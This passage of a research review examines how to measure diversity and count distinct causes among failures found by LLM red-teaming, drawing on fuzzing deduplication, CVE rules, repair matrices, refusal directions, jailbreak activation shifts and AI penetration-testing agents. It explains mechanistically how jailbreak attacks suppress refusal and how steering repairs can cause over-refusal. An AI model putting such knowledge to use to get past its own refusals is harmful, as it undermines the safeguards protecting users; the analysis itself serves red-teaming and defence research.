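The GFlowNets attacker filled more cells than the success-only attacker on all three targets. Pursuing varied embeddings therefore seems to produce some variety of risk and style, more than the paper's argument would suggest, though 20 to 26% of the cells stayed empty. The difference in QD-score between the GFlowNets attacker and the paper's own comes mostly from the number of cells each filled. On Llama-3.1-8B, both had an average confidence of about 0.7 per filled cell.

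But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity measure. GFlowNets changes how the attacker learns as well as what it learns from, and the third method uses several attackers while the others use one. All three were scored by coverage and QD-score, so we also don't know how they would rank on embedding distance. The paper's own method might come first on that measure too, and then the two kinds of diversity would agree about these attackers.

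It also has an advantage, as the multi-step attackers did in the experiments by Beutel and colleagues, because the model that labelled attack styles during training also labelled them for the final scores. The attackers could have learned to suit the way that model labels styles. To check this, the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the same prompts. All nine QD-scores fell, by between 2% and 14%, but their order stayed the same on every target.

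This check is useful, and more papers could include it with little extra work. It rules out the quirks of one style judge as the reason for the lead. It doesn't test the list of styles, which both judges shared, or the risk categories and confidence scores, which the researchers kept fixed. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* acknowledges that a different list of styles could change the scores and leaves that test to future work.

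### What readers notice

There is much less evidence on whether the scores agree with human readers. The most direct comes from Beutel and colleagues, who scored each attacker and then looked at examples of its attacks. The curiosity attacker scored about four times as high as the plain one on both diversity measures (0.08 against 0.02, and 0.21 against 0.05), but they found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its training had rewarded low self-BLEU and low cosine similarity to recent attacks, so it gained some diversity by those measures but little that a reader would recognize.

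This informal reading deserves only moderate weight. The readers knew which attacker had written which examples, and the attacker they criticised was their own version of a competing method. Its training was also unstable, with an average success of 0.69 and a margin of 0.42, so a more stable run might have looked more varied. On the other hand, the readers were contradicting their own scores, and they conclude that the field needs better ways to measure diversity.

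The scores conflict more sharply with the prompt-injection examples printed in their paper. The untrained attacker has the highest diversity on both scores, but for several goals its tenth attempt is identical to its first. Beutel and colleagues also observe that the single-step attacker wrote mostly the same thing in each attempt, while the multi-step attackers changed their text. Yet the single-step attacker's style diversity is 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.50 of the multi-step attacker rewarded for ordinary distance.

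The readers and the scores may both be right, because they compared different pairs of attacks. The scores compare attacks on different goals at the same attempt number, while a person reading down the page compares successive attempts at one goal. An attacker that writes one distinctive message per goal and repeats it ten times will score well across goals and very badly within each goal. A developer who paid for ten attempts per goal would probably care about variety within a goal, and averaging distances within each goal, as Tava did, would have revealed the repetition.

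A proper test would give people two equal-sized samples of attacks without saying where they came from, and ask which is more varied. Several people would have to judge each pair, because no score could match them all if they often disagreed. Samvelyan and colleagues measured agreement between human raters, but on whether replies were safe, not on how varied the attacks were. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* proposes using human feedback to train or test its style judges in future work.

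Readers' answers would depend heavily on how the question is worded. If asked whether the shop messages in Set A cover different subjects, they would say yes, and most scores would agree with them. If asked about tactics, they would probably notice that all four customers assert something false. For Set B, readers who saw only the messages would call them one question sent four times, but readers who also saw the chatbot's replies would probably see four different mistakes.

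## When are two failures the same failure?

Two failures can count as the same if they have the same text, reply, tactic, internal process or fix. Each of these rules gives a different count of distinct failures for the two invented sets of messages to the shop's chatbot.

| Two failures are the same if | Different failures in Set A | Different failures in Set B |
|---|---|---|
| the messages are identical | 4 | 4 |
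| the messages are nearly identical | 4 | 1 |
| the chatbot says or does the same thing | 4 | 4 |
| the messages use the same tactic | 1 | 1 |
| the same process inside the chatbot produces them | 1 | 4 |
| the same repair stops them | 1 | 4 |

Set A has one fault and Set B has four, so comparing replies counts the faults correctly only in Set B, and comparing tactics does so only in Set A.

The last two rules both match the stipulated faults, but they sometimes give different answers. Suppose the chatbot reads dates in customers' messages with one program and dates on receipts with another, and both programs put the month first. Under the process rule, these are two different failures because two processes are at fault. Under the repair rule, they are the same failure because the shop could stop both kinds of mistake by writing every date with the name of the month. Applying the process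 rule to a language model requires experiments that intervene inside it. The repair rule only requires someone to change the system and test it again, and software testers have used it to check their counts.

### Many crashes, few bugs

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of mutated inputs and records which ones make it crash. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so most fuzzers remove duplicates. As *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains, this lets users see roughly how many bugs there are and look at an example of each.

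One method compares execution paths. The fuzzer AFL records the jumps a program makes between blocks of its code and treats a crash as new if its path includes a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks a jump that all earlier crashes had. AFL can therefore count one bug twice if two routes lead to the same faulty function.

The other common method compares call stacks, the chains of function calls that were active when the program crashed. The fuzzer converts the most recent calls, often three to five, into a short code called a stack hash. It then discards any crash whose hash matches an earlier one.

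The number of calls in the hash affects which failures count as the same. Suppose a formatting function damages a text and passes it to a preparing function, which passes it to a printing function, which crashes. A hash of the last three calls is the same whichever part of the program called the formatting function. A hash of the last five also includes the caller, so one bug can produce several hashes. A hash of the last two leaves out the formatting function, so another function that damages texts before the same two steps would produce the same hash.

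*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) checked both methods against bugs distinguished by their fixes. A developer's fix usually works for every input that triggers the bug, not only the one in the bug report. The paper therefore treats two inputs as revealing the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes.

Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that decodes function names, because its developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They then built 812 versions from the program's history, ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each one, and looked for the change that stopped each crash. They added error detectors, which caught cases where the crash had disappeared but the underlying memory error remained. They also read every change that stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug, split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes, and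 ended up with nine bugs.

| Method of counting | Count | Count per real bug |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fixes | 9 | 1 |
| Stack hashes (last three calls) | 595 | 66 |
| Execution paths | 57,044 | over 6,300 |

The last row overstates the problem somewhat, because AFL removes duplicates only within a run, and the total pools many runs. But stack hashes also overcounted badly, with one bug's 31,103 inputs producing 362 hashes. They also grouped different bugs together, since about 16% of hashes matched more than one bug. One bug had only two inputs, and both had hashes that other bugs shared, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of it.

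Removing duplicates this way can also distort a comparison between two searches. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more actual bugs, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

All these numbers come from one program. Klees and colleagues cite a study by van Tonder and colleagues, which also found that both methods overcount in other programs, although the crashes in that study came from mutating inputs already known to crash. *FunFuzz* (2026), a fuzzer for compilers, still removes duplicates by error message and call stack. It reports 14 unique failures in the C compiler GCC, against 9 and 5 for two competitors, but counting by fixes might give a different margin.

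Fuzzers compare what happened inside the program under test, while most diversity scores for red teaming compare only the inputs. There is little reason to expect these scores to count faults more accurately than fuzzers do.

### The rule for published vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed security flaw its own number, so the people who assign numbers need to know what counts as one flaw. A draft from the CVE Program (2016) proposed distinguishing flaws by whether developers could fix them independently, rather than by type of vulnerability. The current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (CVE Program, 2026) use this test, so independently fixable flaws should get different numbers.

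Each number identifies a flaw rather than a fix, and a flaw should get one even if no fix exists yet. Flaws therefore count separately if developers could repair them separately, even if a single update repairs them all. If one error occurs only when another does, such as a buffer overflow that requires an integer overflow, the two count as one vulnerability. When a fix is incomplete, the remaining weakness may get a new number or keep the old one.

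If the assigner can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, the rules recommend giving them a single number. This suits a catalogue whose entries people have already investigated. Applying it literally to 500 chatbot failures that nobody has tried to fix would give a count of one, which is no more informative than a count of 500. The rules also let the assigner decide what "independently fixable" means.

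### Building a repair matrix

The same test works on a model, with the repairs made deliberately instead of taken from its history. Start with *n* failures. Repair the target so that failure *i* no longer occurs, then resend the inputs of all *n* failures and record which ones now get an acceptable reply. Restore the original target and repeat the process for the next failure. The results fill a matrix *R*:

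*R*ᵢⱼ = 1 if the repair made for failure *i* also stops failure *j*, and 0 otherwise

Failures *i* and *j* fall together if *R*ᵢⱼ and *R*ⱼᵢ are both 1.

The engineer repairs A1 (the expired gift card) by making the chatbot check customers' claims against the shop's records, and the natural repair for A2 (the invented membership) is the same. B1 (the misread date) requires a change to how the chatbot reads dates, and B4 (the wrong customer's record) requires a change to how it looks up customers.

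| Repair made for | A1 | A2 | B1 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The groups are {A1, A2}, {B1} and {B4}, so the four failures have three causes. B1 and B4 differ by a single date, but repairing either one does not stop the other.

A full matrix for the 18,444 failures that Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker found would take 18,444 repairs and about 340 million retests. A developer could instead build the matrix for a random sample of the failures, or repair the failures one at a time, leaving each repair in place and skipping any failure that no longer occurs. The second method would need three repairs for the four failures above.

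The matrix need not be symmetric. Suppose the engineer had repaired A1 by checking only gift card expiry dates. The repair for A2, a check on every claim, would still stop A1, but the repair for A1 would no longer stop A2. If repairs stay in place, the count then depends on their order. This pair takes two repairs if the engineer starts with A1, but only one if A2 comes first.

Failures with more than one necessary condition cause a deeper problem. Suppose gold members have sixty days to return an item, and a customer without a membership writes on 1 July: "As a gold member I have sixty days. Refund the toaster I bought on 05/04." The purchase was on 5 April, 87 days earlier. In failure C, the chatbot accepts the membership claim, misreads the date as 4 May, 58 days earlier, and pays the refund.

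Checking the claim would stop C, because the ordinary limit is thirty days. Reading the date correctly would also stop it, because 87 days is too long even for a gold member. The repairs for A1 and B1 therefore both stop C, although neither repair stops the other failure. Whether C is grouped with A1 or B1 depends on which repair the engineer chooses. There are two faults and C needs both, but a list of separate groups can't represent this.

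### When the repair is retraining

Retraining a neural network to fix one failure may also fix unrelated failures, because retraining adjusts many of the network's internal numbers at once. In ordinary software, a fix can be more contained. For example, a programmer can change how a shop's software reads dates without affecting anything else.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, ran a version of the repair test on image classifiers. They clustered the images a classifier got wrong, retrained the classifier on the original training data plus 85% of one cluster, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each of two classifiers. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the test with three clusters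 from each of four datasets, one of them text.

| What the model processes | Correct in the same cluster after retraining | Correct in other clusters after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (12-layer ConvNet) | 67% | 28% |
| Small photographs (ResNet20) | 69% | 30% |
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Road images from a car | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

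The original models got all these inputs wrong, so every percentage would have been zero before retraining. Both papers conclude that the clusters correspond to distinct faults. The large gap between the columns supports this, but the last column is well above zero. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones.

Another explanation is that retraining corrects some borderline inputs whatever data one adds. Whichever of the ten clusters the researchers used to retrain the ConvNet, it got between 27.1% and 28.6% of the inputs in other clusters right. If the improvement came from links between particular faults, it would probably vary more, although averaging over many clusters hides some variation. A sham repair, which retrains with the same settings but without any of the failures, would help to decide between the explanations. Researchers could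 subtract the share of failures it corrects from the share corrected by the real repair.

The averages also hide which clusters improve after retraining on another, which a repair matrix should show. The ConvNet had 187 clusters. If retraining on one of them completely repaired one other, the average would rise by less than half a percentage point, assuming all clusters count equally. A cause shared by two clusters could therefore go unnoticed. *CAFD* (2026) nonetheless uses this kind of clustering to count faults, and treats a fault as detected once a test set contains one input from its cluster.

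A repair may correct only some of the failures in a cluster, so the matrix also needs a cut-off for counting the cluster as repaired. *GIST* (2023) reports a similar test, in which retraining a text classifier on one cluster corrected all the failures tested in that cluster and an average of 55% in the others. With a cut-off of 50%, much of that repair's row in the matrix could be ones, while with a cut-off of 90%, only the first cluster might qualify. A matrix for a chatbot needs a cut-off too, because the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

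### Repairs that are too broad or too narrow

Even without side effects from retraining, the count depends on how much each repair changes. If every repair makes the target refuse all requests, a judge that checks only for harm will record a 1 in every cell of the matrix, and all the failures will appear to have one cause. (This would not happen with Set B, where a refusal is itself a failure.) If each repair is a filter that blocks only the exact input of one failure, the matrix will have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and *n* failures will appear to have *n* causes. Separate filters for the phrases "gift card", "gold member", "half price" and "safe to eat" would split Set A's single fault into four.

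Narrow repairs are a familiar problem in software. *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of programs that write fixes automatically, describes a bug reported with a crashing input of size 13. A fix tailored to that input can leave the program crashing at size 7. The survey's remedy is to find a condition that covers all the inputs that trigger the crash, and to repair the program for every input that meets it.

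Researchers can rarely work out such a condition exactly for a language model, so they test repairs on variants instead. *Rapid Response* (2024) scores defences on the attack strategy they were built to stop, on unseen variants of that strategy, and on harmless requests that the model should still answer.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tests around individual failures. For each collected request that a particular model had answered harmfully, another language model wrote 29 neighbours. Nineteen are reworded, translated or misspelt versions of the request. The other ten are harmless, but copy either its structure or its key words. The correction score is the share of harmful requests (the original and its 19 versions) that the model refuses after a repair. The preservation score is the share of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

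They tested four repair methods that alter the model's activations while it processes an input. The table shows the results for Gemma 4B, along with the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Repair method | Correction | Preservation | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
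| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

AdaSteer and AST stopped almost the same share of harmful requests, but AST also made the model refuse more than 70% of the harmless neighbours. A repair matrix that contained only failures would not distinguish them. CAST barely changed the MMLU score while preservation fell by 22 points, so checking general ability is not enough either. The matrix also needs a baseline, because the unrepaired model (first row) already refused 18% of the harmful requests. A refusal after a repair therefore isn't always due to the repair.

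A repair that stops many failures is hard to interpret without tests on harmless inputs. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a model that takes images as well as text. The repair used a direction in the model's activations that separated successful attacks from refused ones. A direction estimated from one category of harm, such as violence or financial harm, worked on the other four about as well as a general direction did, and average attack success rates for the two were within 1.8 percentage points of each other. If failures stopped by the same repair count as the same failure, then failures from all five categories are mostly the same. They may share a cause, or the repair may make the model refuse more requests of any kind.

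The same doubt applies to *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), in which adding a prefix to the model's input reduced the attack success rate on Gemma-9B from 68% to 0%. No attack succeeded, so every failure in that test would fall into one group. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 2.3 to 9.0, which could be a sign of damage, although the safety-trained model used for comparison also scored 9.0.

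A repair can also create failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They warn that reducing one kind can worsen another. A matrix of existing failures can't show new ones, because all its inputs already fail, so the retest also needs inputs that the original target handled correctly.

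### Counting relative to a class of repairs

The number of causes is meaningless unless we specify which repairs are allowed, because a broad enough repair can reduce the count to one and a narrow enough repair can raise it to *n*. We can answer this objection by stating the count relative to a named class of repairs that leave normal behaviour intact. Set A then has one cause if the allowed repairs are changes to how the chatbot checks claims, and four if they are blocked phrases. Klees and colleagues similarly require fixes to be minimal.

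For a language model, the class of repairs should specify the method and its limits, such as half an hour of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. It should also require a repair to work on a minimum share of reworded versions of the failure, which excludes repairs that are too narrow. The repaired model should still have to answer a minimum share of similar harmless requests, which excludes repairs that are too broad.

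Chen and colleagues' experiments offer a partial template. They gave each method about 30 minutes of training and rejected it if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. In their experiments on larger models, they also rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests. They required improvement on three to five benchmarks at once, and found that the results of optimising for only one did not generalise. Canesse and colleagues' results suggest adding harmless requests that closely resemble the failure.

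This makes the count depend on the tools available, so a better repair method may merge failures that earlier methods kept apart. That is acceptable for a developer planning repairs, because the count estimates how many repairs of a given kind the failures require. The count also allows a fair comparison between two searches if both use the same class of repairs and the same cut-offs, but the comparison holds only for that class. For example, Set B has more causes than Set A when the repairs are general changes to the chatbot, but the same number when they are filters that block exact messages.

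A strict class of repairs may contain none that works. Suppose the class requires at least 80% on both correction and preservation. Canesse and colleagues' main experiment tests four methods on four models, and only 4 of the 16 combinations reach both levels: three on Qwen 3B, one on Gemma 4B, and none on Mistral 7B or Llama 8B. These are averages over 50 failures per model, so some individual repairs may still qualify. If no allowed repair can stop a failure, the matrix has no row for it, and the rule can't determine which other failures share its cause.

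## Do differently worded failures have different causes?

Researchers can look for shared causes without repairing the target model, by comparing how different attacks change its activations. Most of this work concerns attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers ask whether attacks that look nothing alike do this in the same way.

### Different attacks, similar shifts

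In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of attack on four open chat models that are now old. Some types place the request inside a piece of creative writing, some give the model a character to play, and some append a machine-generated string that makes no sense to a reader. They used the same 352 harmful requests throughout, so they could compare each request with and without an attack.

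Each layer of a language model computes a long list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Ball and colleagues took the list from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. For each request, they subtracted the activations without the attack from the activations with it. The average of these differences over *n* requests is the attack type's shift, which they call a jailbreak vector:

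shift = (1/*n*) × Σ (activations with the attack − activations without it)

On a two-dimensional plot, the differences for single requests formed a separate group for each attack type. In two of the models, related attack types, such as those that impose odd style rules, also lay near each other. Even the nonsense strings written separately for each request formed a group. A person sorting the prompts by tactic would have made much the same groups.

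The average shifts were nevertheless quite similar. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas two random vectors of several thousand numbers would have a similarity close to 0.

An example with three activations shows how both findings can hold. Suppose one attack type shifts the activations by (1, 1, 0) and another by (1, 0, 1), which gives the shifts a cosine similarity of 0.5. A plot of the second and third activations separates the two types completely, but both types raise the first activation by 1. If the model answers harmful requests whenever the first activation is high, subtracting the first type's shift should stop the second type too, because it leaves (0, −1, 1) and so returns the first activation to 0.

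Ball and colleagues ran this test on the attack types that worked well on each model. For each type, they took 20 successful attacks that they had not used to compute its shift. They subtracted one type's shift from the activations at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. All the shifts had the same length, and a random vector of that length served as a control. The success rate was 100% before the subtraction, and the table gives the average rate after it.

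| Model | Attack types tested | After subtracting an attack type's shift | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 0 to 13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 0 to 14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0 to 0.4% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 0 to 11% | 71% |

These averages include attacks of the same type as the shift, which the shift should stop most easily, but excluding them would change the averages little. Even if they contributed nothing to the highest average, 13.85%, the other 12 types would average only 15.0%.

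The random vector stopped roughly three to four attacks in ten, partly by damaging the replies. With one attack type on Qwen, it cut success to 30% because the model produced short fragments that didn't answer the prompt. The attack shifts mostly led to ordinary refusals, so the gap between the last two columns probably understates the difference between them and the random vector.

The experiment also worked in reverse. Adding a shift to harmful requests that contained no attack produced harmful replies in 27% to 93% of cases, depending on the shift and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The shifts must therefore contain some of what makes the attacks succeed, not just the difference in length between prompts with and without an attack.

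### A direction that controls refusal

The part that the shifts share may be a direction that controls refusal, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations, and in each model they found one such direction that controlled refusal.

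Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The removal used the same kind of projection that Beutel and colleagues use to remove goals from embeddings.

Arditi and colleagues also traced how one attack, a nonsense string added to 128 harmful requests, affected this direction in a small Qwen model. The string lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. The components that normally contribute most to the direction usually take their information mainly from the request, but during the attack they took it mainly from the string.

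This causal account is fuller than one based on an average shift, because it connects something in the prompt to a change in particular components, and that change to the missing refusal. But it covers only one string and one model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim to have explained such attacks in general.

Removing the direction didn't always disable refusal either. The modified Llama-2 70B gave harmful replies to 4.4% of test requests when given its default instructions, and 62.9% without them. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger.

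### Blocking the last step

The results so far show that one intervention can stop many kinds of attack. The example of the shop's chatbot shows why this doesn't establish that the attacks have the same cause.

In failure A2, the chatbot refunds postage because it accepts a customer's false claim to be a gold member. Suppose another customer bought a lamp on 06/05, meaning 6 May, and asks for a refund on 1 July. The thirty-day refund period is over, but the chatbot reads the date as 5 June and pays. Both refunds go through the same payment program, so switching it off would stop both. It would also stop every other wrongful refund, whatever its cause, and every rightful one.

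If a model refuses whenever activations along some direction are high enough, raising those activations will stop any attack that works by lowering them, however it lowers them. The results in the table therefore don't establish whether the twelve attack types share one cause or have twelve different ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or similar reply. These include replies to harmful requests, questions with missing information, requests for tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat it as a person.

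On Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, the same range that Ball and colleagues found for attacks. Ball and colleagues described this as considerable similarity, while Joad and colleagues describe it as evidence that the directions are distinct. Both descriptions are defensible, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 can share a large component and still differ substantially.

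Joad and colleagues then added each direction separately while the model answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The direction for incomplete questions worked almost as well as the one for dangerous requests, though it was much weaker on the two other models tested. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with some leading to warnings about harm and others to brief statements of confusion.

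Models can refuse a question because it is incomplete or because it is dangerous, and steering towards either kind of refusal can stop a harmful reply. The transfer that Ball and colleagues found between attack types is therefore weak evidence that the attacks share a cause. Their steering results also cover only harmful requests, so subtracting a shift may have effects too broad to identify a cause.

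Removing directions gave different results from adding them. Adding a direction tests whether it can produce refusals, while removing it tests whether refusals depend on it. On Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions eliminated between 0% and 14% of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together eliminated 81%. This suggests that the 11 kinds share a substantial common part that no single kind captures well. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because the paper's text describes a much stronger effect from removing the safety direction than these figures imply.

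### Evidence for several mechanisms

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. They used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, instead of averaging activations over prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also control refusal.

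Perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism, because later layers combine what earlier layers compute. Removing one direction early in the model changed the activations along another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard: two directions are independent only if removing either leaves activations along the other unchanged in every layer. They trained new directions to come close to this standard and found several that still controlled refusal, although each additional one had a weaker effect.

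On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once produced more harmful replies, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard refusal direction. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that refusal can fail in more than one way.

This is weaker evidence about attacks that people actually find. The researchers searched for these directions deliberately, and a model could have several ways to stop refusing while most attacks use only one. They showed that a prompt can suppress one of the independent directions, with a 36% success rate, but they had optimised the prompt to do so. All the directions also came from training on the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

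Attacks may also act at different stages. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when an attack suppresses its refusal. So one attack might keep the model from detecting harm, while another might suppress the refusal without affecting detection.

Measurements by Ball and colleagues fit this possibility. Most of the successful attacks lowered activations along a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop didn't match the success rate. On Qwen, a role-play attack that succeeded on 97% of requests lowered these activations comparatively little. However, they took the main measurement at the end of the prompt, where activations also reflect the coming refusal. When they recomputed the direction from all the tokens in the prompt, the drop was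 smaller in three of the four models, so some of the apparent reduction in harm detection may have been reduced refusal.

### Can one attack type predict another?

If different types of attack succeed for the same reason, a classifier trained to recognise success in some types should recognise it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 35 attack types and 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations at the last token of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

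The probes were at least 70% accurate on new prompts from attack types they had seen in training, and more than 80% accurate on three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack types, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently better on only one model, a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

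Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack types exploit different features of the prompt. The probes' failure to transfer supports this, but a probe can also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of two attack types, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. A probe that detects only the attack type, and predicts success for the first and failure for the second, will be 90% accurate. It will have learned nothing about why either attack works, so it won't help predict whether a third type succeeds. Balancing successes and failures overall doesn't remove this shortcut.

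The probes had learned more than that, because changing activations in the direction a probe associated with success made the models comply with harmful requests more often. But this doesn't show that each attack type has its own cause. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

Their results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues. Several features of a prompt could each weaken refusal, with the last part of the process largely the same in every case. Whether that counts as one cause or several depends on which repairs are allowed. The attacks would count as one failure if the repair strengthened refusal in general, but as separate failures if it trained the model to recognise each disguise.

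This evidence comes from open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, because the experiments need access to activations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from the newer Qwen3-8B by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. But Qwen3-8B is also small, and results from small open models may not carry over to the largest proprietary ones.

### Many paths to three vulnerabilities

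Causes are easier to count when the researcher has built them in. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each run 100 penetration tests, or authorised attacks, on a purpose-built computer system. The system had three deliberate vulnerabilities: a web shop open to database attacks, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read confidential files.

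One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, used 98 "unique attack strategies" in 100 runs. At each turn, the model labelled what it was doing with one of six phases, such as scanning the system, attacking the web shop or attacking the file server. A strategy is the sequence of labels in a run, and two strategies count as different if their sequences differ anywhere. Since a label can occur several times in a row, one extra turn of scanning is apparently enough to create a new strategy.

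GPT-4o-mini's runs also averaged 24 turns, which gave the sequences many chances to diverge. Erdem's control program added variation by prompting a model to move on if it stayed in one attack phase for three turns.

The table compares three of the models. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 4 because server failures cut short 39 of its runs and because it ran with a setting that makes output more random. The last column is calculated from Erdem's counts.

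| Attacker model | Unique sequences in 100 runs | Average turns per run | Runs that exploited all three vulnerabilities | Average number exploited per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 24.0 | 56 | 2.50 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 69 | 11.8 | 25 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 16.2 | 85 | 2.69 |

The clearest result comes from GPT-4o-mini's 56 fully successful runs. Each used a different sequence, but all of them exploited the same three vulnerabilities, so counting sequences would have overestimated the number of faults by a factor of almost 19. Gemini produced half as many different sequences as GPT-4o-mini but exploited slightly more vulnerabilities per run.

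Even here, an attack can't always be matched to a single cause. In 49 runs, GPT-4o-mini read a password on the open file server and tried it on the remote login. Breaking in this way requires both the exposed file and a login that accepts the password in it. Closing the file server would block this route, but an attacker could still guess the weak password.

The experiment shows that a count of paths can approach its maximum even when there are very few causes. It can't show whether more varied attackers generally find more faults, because there were only three to find and each model found all three in at least some runs. An attacker that tried more sequences might well have an advantage on a system with hundreds of vulnerabilities.

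### Diversity and faults in image classifiers

Tests on image classifiers can include many more faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who also retrained classifiers on clusters of errors, examined whether more diverse sets of test images reveal more of those clusters. They compared three diversity scores across four datasets and five networks. Geometric diversity, which measures the volume spanned by the images' embeddings, was the most successful. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, the square of this volume is 1 − *c*², which is 1 if the embeddings are at right angles and 0 if they are identical.

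Sets with higher geometric diversity tended to contain errors from more clusters. This is the closest available evidence that a diversity score can help predict the number of faults. But the clusters and the diversity score both came from image embeddings produced by the same kind of encoder. Images that are farther apart in that space are more likely to fall into different clusters, so some of the association would exist even if the clusters had little to do with faults. The retraining results make it unlikely that the clusters have so little to do with faults, but they don't show how much of the association remains after accounting for the shared embeddings.

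Aghababaeyan and colleagues also found that geometric diversity predicted faults far better than neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Neuron coverage resembles code coverage in ordinary software testing, which measures how much of a program the tests execute. The result may be surprising, because neuron coverage depends on the model under test.

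*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) modified methods for generating misleading images so that the images would also activate more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular classes. The study measured defects by misclassified images rather than distinct causes, so it doesn't settle how coverage relates to the number of faults, but it does show that measuring the target's internal activity is not enough to make a score useful.

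None of the language-model red-teaming studies discussed so far reports a correlation between a standard diversity score, such as self-BLEU or average embedding distance, and a count of causes. Measuring that correlation would require many equal-sized sets of failures from the same target, a diversity score for each set, and a count of the repairs each set needs. The count would have to come from repairing the target and retesting the failures, because counting clusters in the embeddings used for the diversity score would partly compare the score with itself.

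## How is novelty scored, and what does a falling rate of new finds show?

The same failure can be new against one archive and old against another, and papers use very different archives to score novelty.

### New to whom?

| Archive | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Earlier finds of the same run | This search hasn't returned anything similar yet |
| Seed prompts (the examples a search starts from) | The search has moved away from its starting point |
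| Public benchmarks and known attacks | Researchers haven't published anything similar |
| Failures that people found | Human testers missed it |
| The developer's own list of faults | The developer has something new to repair |

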